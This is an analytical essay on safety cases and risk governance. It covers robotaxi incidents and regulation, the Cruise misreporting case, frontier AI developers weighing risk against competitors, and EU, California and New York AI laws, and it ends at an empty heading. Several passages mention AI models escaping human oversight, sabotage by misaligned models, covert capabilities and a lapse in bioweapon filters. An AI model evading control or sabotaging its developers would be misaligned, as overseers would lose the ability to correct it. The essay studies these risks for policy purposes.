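On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after two incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and mentioned the workers in construction zones.

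Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in other states. It had already had similar problems in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, and that the November incidents happened despite the recall's corrections and an earlier restriction.

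Waymo's safety figures are consistent with the ban because they exclude freeways. Even if they included freeways, a near miss with a road crew would not count as an injury. The DMV judged the danger to a particular group without waiting for someone to get hurt. School buses are a similar case. Koopman and Widen imagined a fleet that halved road deaths but whose victims were all children getting on or off a school bus, which they admitted was unlikely. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing.

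Other harms may happen some distance from the car, such as when a traffic jam delays an ambulance several streets away, an example from Menon and Alexander. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo cars have also shut down there during a power cut. If a patient died because a stopped robotaxi held up an ambulance, Waymo's comparison wouldn't include the death, because there was no crash. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid it and falls. Waymo has a fair reason for this, because police records don't count untouched human-driven cars either, but the comparison then misses such harm from both kinds of driver.

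A power cut can also stop hundreds of cars at once, which is called a common mode failure. Koopman and Widen warn that forecasts assuming cars fail independently could miss this.

California has responded with rules for how companies run the service as well as how the cars drive. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers emergency services, congestion, accessibility and job losses among taxi drivers as well as road danger.

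### What Cruise told regulators

A regulator can act on a danger only if it knows what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

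Cruise employees met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, which they didn't mention. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The DMV said Cruise hadn't shown it the dragging at all, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

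Cruise could truthfully say that a human driver had started the crash, but that didn't explain why its own car then dragged the pedestrian. Regulators most needed to know about the dragging, because the same software could do it to someone else. Partly for this reason, Koopman and Widen argue that safety figures should include crashes where the driverless car wasn't at fault.

Cruise claimed a much better safety record than human drivers before it suspended operations. Koopman notes in Autonomous Vehicle International that this claim didn't save the company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The injured woman's experience suggests that a safety case needs a way for outsiders to learn about harm without relying on the company's summary.

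### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot helps with driving but requires the driver to pay attention, so the company can treat the driver as the final check on the system, as the note-taker's manufacturer treats the doctor. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

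Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and Tesla stressed that he had accepted responsibility for the crash from the start.

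In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs.

McGee's agreement to supervise the car might have settled some questions between him and Tesla, but Benavides Leon and Angulo hadn't agreed to anything. The jury assigned Tesla part of the fault despite McGee's admission. A safety case for a system like Autopilot would therefore have to consider how often drivers look away and who is in front of the car when they do.

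Tesla said it would appeal the verdict and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026. One jury's verdict on one crash doesn't bind other courts, and most of the money was meant to punish Tesla rather than compensate for the harm. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash.

### Britain's safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require a minister to authorise self-driving vehicles before they can operate in Great Britain without a human monitoring them. The minister must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer with them than without them. Both aims could be met even if more pedestrians died, as long as enough passengers' lives were saved.

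The draft statement, which the government published in June 2026, deals with particular groups more directly. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten principles, three of which concern the people around the car:

- Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
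- Principle 7 is that they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.
- Principle 8 is that they should interact safely with emergency services.

The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". A minister would probably apply the word to the 50 percent rise in pedestrian deaths in the worked example, but perhaps not to a rise from 20 to 21. The European Commission's ethics report would rule out both. The department also set a stricter standard when it explained its principle, saying that better road safety overall shouldn't come at the expense of any group.

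In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*, Clinch and Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts similarly object that the draft asks vehicles only to "seek" to minimise risk and to "be considerate around" vulnerable people. They wanted an obligation to take active steps to reduce risk, though they accepted that this might be too ambitious at first.

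The draft is more demanding about the human driver used for comparison. Under principle 10, that driver should be British, unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published crash figures wouldn't meet that standard, because they compare its cars with average American drivers. Waymo has also compared its software with a model of an alert, sober driver, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

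The government decided against a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. Authorisation will instead depend on whether a car behaves as a careful driver would, and the minister must publish an annual report on the fleet's performance. The industry body techUK supports this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* and asks for flexibility in applying the principles.

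None of this was fully in force in late 2026. The consultation closed in September, the department was analysing the responses in October, and Parliament still had to approve the final statement. According to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027. A planned United Nations regulation would also require manufacturers to submit a structured safety case.

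Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence worried that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. The department's summary of the responses, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists the types of the 65 organisations that replied. Seven were vehicle manufacturers or technology developers, and eleven were safety and road user groups. None was a disability group, although principle 7 is meant to protect disabled people, among others.

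## Judging a model against competitors' models

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers because people would otherwise do the driving. Some frontier developers compare their models with competitors' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a developer can argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the existing danger. The developer is then claiming that its model makes things only slightly worse, which is different from claiming that the model is safe enough.

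### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, and marginal risk is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes four possible baselines for frontier AI: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

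The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a model appears to add. Suppose the yearly chance of terrorists causing an epidemic would be 0.1 percent without any AI, 0.3 percent with only the models of 2023, and 1 percent with the models that rivals offer today. A new model would raise the chance to 1.1 percent.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Increase once the new model is out |
|---|---|---|
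| No AI | 0.1% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Models of 2023 | 0.3% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Rivals' current models | 1.0% | 0.1 percentage points |

Rivals caused most of the first two increases, so blaming the developer for the full amount would be unfair. But the public faces a risk of 1.1 percent a year whichever increase the developer reports.

Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating their probability, whereas testers can compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model. Other industries use marginal risk too. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French name means "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the standard tends to rise as technology improves.

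Comparing a model with competitors' models can lower the safety standard, because the least careful company may set it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they give is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI developers.

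### How rivals became the baseline

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy had a narrow exception for the behaviour of others. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it, but only after consulting government authorities.

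Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It now applied if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

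OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025, and that version was still current when Williams and colleagues wrote in October of that year. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with high or critical capability in a dangerous area and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own on four conditions:

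- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's
- it shares information to support that claim

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition only partly prevents one, because the minimum it sets depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival weakened them again, OpenAI could do the same and still be slightly more careful, and only the first condition would restrict it.

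Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that sentence in September but still allowed for weaker security on a model similar to public models that had weaker security. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models could each stay below the threshold because the other exists. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with tools that are already available. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

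In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave rivals' behaviour a central role. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times without restoring the old commitment.

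### Why one company's restraint may not help

In the current version (3.4) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasons that the public is exposed to every developer's models, so the risk that matters is the combined risk from all of them. If one careful company stops for a year to build better safeguards while three careless ones continue, the public still faces the risk from those three. The careful company also falls behind, so it can no longer do safety research on the most capable models and may have less influence on the industry. In Anthropic's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

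OpenAI argues more narrowly that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk everyone already faces and limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to security against model theft, which it considers of limited use to society unless the whole industry adopts it. Protecting one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equivalent model from another.

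Safeguards also take time and money, which can put a stricter company at a disadvantage. None of the frameworks gives this as a reason, but Williams and colleagues think companies may have it in mind. They add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. If he is right about Anthropic, its marginal risk is negative. Rivals can copy a careful company's published safety techniques, and they may improve their own practices to compete for staff, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

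Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He wants AI development to slow down, but he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too.

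Competitors' models are a poor baseline when a developer has sped up their development, because the comparison treats those models as if they would have existed anyway. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's latest Risk Report, competitors copy Claude's abilities by training on its outputs, use Claude in their own research, learn from Anthropic's discoveries as they spread, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. If a competitor built a dangerous model with Claude's help and Anthropic then used that model as its baseline, Anthropic would be attributing to the competitor some of the risk it had helped create.

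### What version 3 requires

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main threat, the report must estimate the absolute risk that remains after the company's safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where the company adds little to the total.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), its first under the new policy, uses "absolute" risk to mean the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This prevents the company from using a careless rival to make its own record look better. But the risk people actually face could be much higher if some developers are less careful than Anthropic.

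If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards compared with its own
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or developing stronger ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

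Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what to develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to keep the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The officer is responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means, presumably including what counts as a major role. One of the two people who normally decide could therefore influence whether the board and the trust must approve the report.

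Version 3 doesn't allow Anthropic to drop every safeguard as soon as a rival does. The company plans to maintain or improve its current protections against helping people make known types of chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. What it gave up was the promise to stop if it couldn't make a more capable model safe enough. It replaced that promise with commitments that depend on its competitors:

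| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
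| A close race with at least one careless rival | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The collective action argument is about the last situation, which is probably the most dangerous and may not be far off. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has helped double the pace of progress. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors in November 2026 that it might soon reach this threshold. It was also considering a further update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

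Anthropic and OpenAI also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its own safeguards, so it keeps them if it can't tell. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, and without that evidence it is free to continue. OpenAI's rule is closer to a safety case's presumption that a system is unsafe.

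### What the August 2026 report concluded

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapon low, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic published its latest report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The assessment included Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than anything Anthropic had released. People outside the company can't use Model 2 but could still be harmed if it caused a catastrophe.

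Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks more like a safety case than a collection of test results. Its section on misalignment argues from eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts several of these claims but rejects the seventh, that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The company identified eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, and he objects that having an answer to each is weak evidence about dangers nobody listed.

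Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, the company accepted that this could change as its models become more capable. In Mowshowitz's summary, the benefits it listed include its safety research, its support for some AI laws, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and the information it publishes about risk. In February, it had described the main benefit as staying in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". Hansson's rule against trading real risks for hypothetical benefits would require stronger evidence than that.

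Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the benefits justify the risks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic obviously can't be objective about this, although he sees merit on both sides. In Hansson's terms, the company decides and benefits, while most people who would suffer in a catastrophe are third parties. These third parties may also benefit from safer AI, but they have no say in whether that benefit is worth the risk.

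The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the February report, it found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR later questioned Anthropic's methods again but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

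Anthropic rates the absolute risks as low, so it doesn't appear to have needed the special procedure for marginal risk. That procedure will be tested if Anthropic rates a risk as high and wants to continue because its rivals are continuing.

### Can a company judge a rival's safeguards?

Williams and colleagues explain that, to justify lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. The frameworks don't describe how to do any of this.

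Developers struggle to judge the risk of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while still determining whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps but requires the rival's cooperation.

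Safeguards are harder still to assess from outside. A company may keep them secret so that attackers can't study them, and two different techniques can give equal protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For eleven months, the company ran conversations with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz explains that the system had labelled these conversations as internal use. A developer can overlook such a gap in its own safeguards for most of a year, so a competitor is unlikely to know how well those safeguards work.

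A company might overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake can give the company an excuse to relax its own precautions. Commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. OpenAI's promise to share information would let others check its reasoning, but they could check little of it if the rival kept its safeguards secret.

### When a second unsafe model makes no difference

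Suppose the company gets the comparison right. Whether its own safeguards still matter then depends on the kind of harm.

The case for lowering safety standards is strongest for deliberate misuse. If terrorists can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model with the same abilities may not add much risk. According to Williams and colleagues, this is true only if the terrorists know the first model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two models together.

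The first two conditions are questionable. Terrorists may never have heard of the more dangerous model, or may lack the computing equipment to run it. They may already use a popular chatbot, though, and if its developer removes the safeguards, they gain access to its dangerous capabilities. The third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and another at solving laboratory problems.

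Accidents are different because each company's users face a separate risk. Suppose two companies each have a chatbot with 100 million users. Bad health advice seriously harms one user in ten million each year with good safeguards, and one in a million with poor ones. If both companies have good safeguards, 20 people are harmed each year. If one company relaxes its safeguards, the total rises to 110, and if the other then does the same, it rises to 200. The second company's decision adds 90 injuries a year, as many as it would have added if the first company had stayed careful.

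The argument is also weak for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1 percent chance of escaping, could roughly double the risk compared with one. Several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code or strategies.

### Five developers and ten small increases

Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident is:

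1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

Each developer could truthfully say that it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of at least one accident. This assumes that the models fail independently. If a shared flaw made them fail together, that chance would be lower, but several accidents could happen at once. If one accident made others more likely, the chance could be higher.

Now suppose the danger comes from a single terrorist group that can switch freely between the five models and needs help from only one. If any of them will help, the group has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The table compares the two cases.

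| | Five independent accident risks | One group that needs any one model |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 4.9% | 1% |
| Reduction if one developer removes its risk | 0.96 percentage points | 0 |
| Reduction if all five do | 4.9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The five developers' marginal risks from accidents add up to nearly the whole danger, so a company that reports its share honestly leaves little out. In the case of the terrorist group, each developer's marginal risk is zero, so the total is also zero, even though the developers could prevent the attack together. The argument for lowering safeguards is most accurate in this second case, but it leaves no developer responsible for the attack.

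Risk can also build up over time. Suppose companies release ten models in turn, and each increases the total risk by 10 percent over what it was just before. Every developer might reasonably call its own increase small, but the total grows by a factor of:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would grow to about 2.6 in 1,000. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

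A fixed baseline shows how much risk has grown. If every company had to compare current risk with the risk in 2023, the tenth developer would report that risk had more than doubled. Anthropic uses this kind of baseline in one place, its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons, where it gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example. A fixed baseline doesn't show how much each company contributed, but it does keep developers from treating the risk added by earlier releases as normal.

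### The asbestos mines

Williams and colleagues compare the terrorist problem to the case of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the five companies protects the worker, who develops the disease. Each company could correctly argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer.

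Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. They set aside the usual "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without one defendant's conduct, because applying it to each company separately would excuse them all. Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face similar claims, though they don't offer a full legal analysis. A developer that had introduced a safeguard and then weakened it to match a rival might have a particularly weak defense, since it could hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

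Comparing a model with its rivals is still reasonable in some cases. If attackers know about and can easily use a freely downloadable model that gives the same dangerous help, a filter on a company's own model may do little except inconvenience legitimate users. The company could fairly relax that filter, provided outsiders can check the comparison. The same evidence wouldn't justify relaxing the company's protections against accidents or loss of control.

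Anthropic's separate worry about falling behind is a reason not to stop development alone, but it doesn't justify giving up safeguards that barely slow a company down. The argument also depends on the prediction that a careful company would use its position to make the whole industry safer, which Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing.

Under either argument, no one is responsible for the total risk. A developer can publish its own risk and its guesses about competitors, but it can't inspect their models or make them accept a limit. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties could reject an argument that all five developers were making about each other.

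## Which harms AI laws make developers assess

Lawmakers have begun to decide which risks frontier developers must write about, although no single government controls every developer. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require the largest companies to produce safety documents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. All three laws focus on disasters. They barely cover harms like those caused by the chatbot Grok, which produced sexualised pictures of many real people who had never used it around the turn of 2026.

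### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" (the Act, quoted by Emergo by UL). The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

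Developers can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has them start with a broad list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, discrimination and "non-consensual intimate images". The developer then works out which of these risks are systemic. Four always count:

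- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A developer can drop other harms at this stage if much weaker models could also cause them, no matter how many people would be hurt. The independent experts who chaired the drafting favour a narrow reading of the duties. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and worry that hundreds of models will soon exceed the computing threshold.

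The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The developer sets its own limit

A developer that signs the Code must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, for each of the four fixed risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and allow a margin for weak tests and safeguards that fail. The developer can't go ahead if the risk isn't acceptable.

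The developer normally sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market, with "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A Model Report is therefore much closer to a safety case than a system card is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

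But the Code sets no maximum level of risk, so the developer both chooses the standard and argues that it has met it. The developer also doesn't have to ask the people at risk what they would accept. The Code mentions community consultations and interviews with members of the public only as examples of ways to gather information, in a list that also includes web searches. A developer must describe whether outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it may answer that they don't. It must give independent evaluators access to many of its models, but their role is to test the models, not to represent people who might be harmed.

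The public may not see the argument either. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, but the developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code is stricter about harm that has already happened. If a model leads to even one death, the developer must report it within 10 days. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to even one person's physical or mental health. The report must identify the victim or affected group, so a developer might have to identify a victim whose kind of injury it had left out of its Model Report.

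### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

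- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people. It was later lowered to 50, but the list of three routes probably has more effect on which harms the definition covers. Suppose a manufacturer uses a frontier model to write software for hospital drug pumps, and one faulty update gives 200 patients a fatal overdose, four times the threshold. The accident would probably fall outside the definition, even if it killed 2,000 people, because nobody made a weapon, the model did nothing like murder, and it never escaped anyone's control.

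SB 53 is stricter than some companies' frameworks about comparisons with rivals. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't exclude the risk from a dangerous answer just because a competitor's chatbot already gives it. The EU's Code is more lenient on one point, because it exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is free to download.

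Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Unlike signatories of the EU's Code, they don't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

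These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a particular model until it makes that model available to others. State officials might therefore learn that an internal model was dangerous while the people it endangered did not, unless the company chose to tell them, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Some details could help thieves or attackers, which is a good reason to keep those details secret, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding the overall level of risk.

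### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final Act has no such ban. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, calls the final Act narrower and less punitive than the June version.

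The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the three routes to harm. It adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. Its rules on internal use are similar, except that the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

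Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies two larger differences. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services will also have broad power to write further rules, which could in principle require developers to explain more.

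Members of the public can report incidents in both states, but the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue over a violation. It leaves their rights under other laws intact, whereas an Illinois bill would limit developers' liability if they publish a safety report.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to meet duties in force since August 2025 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
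| Risks to assess | Four fixed risks, plus others the developer finds to be systemic | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, by three routes | Same as California |
| Must the developer argue that the risk is acceptable? | Yes, by its own criteria | No | No |
| Must it consult the people at risk? | No | No | No |

### How twelve companies define acceptable risk

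All three regimes let the developer set the limit, so much depends on what developers write in their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave every framework a score, with quotations from it, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

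Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting existing practices.

The companies did particularly badly at defining how much risk they would tolerate, and all scored below 25 percent. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then can't easily examine that limit or notice when it weakens. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking.

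Vague wording gives the company a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they did. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this study, so the group was partly marking companies against its own ideas. Frameworks have also changed since the scoring. But the finding about risk limits doesn't depend much on the exact scores, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

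A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean better protection for outsiders. The benchmark calls for a maximum risk stated as a probability and a severity, which a company could give without specifying who would be harmed.

### The Grok images

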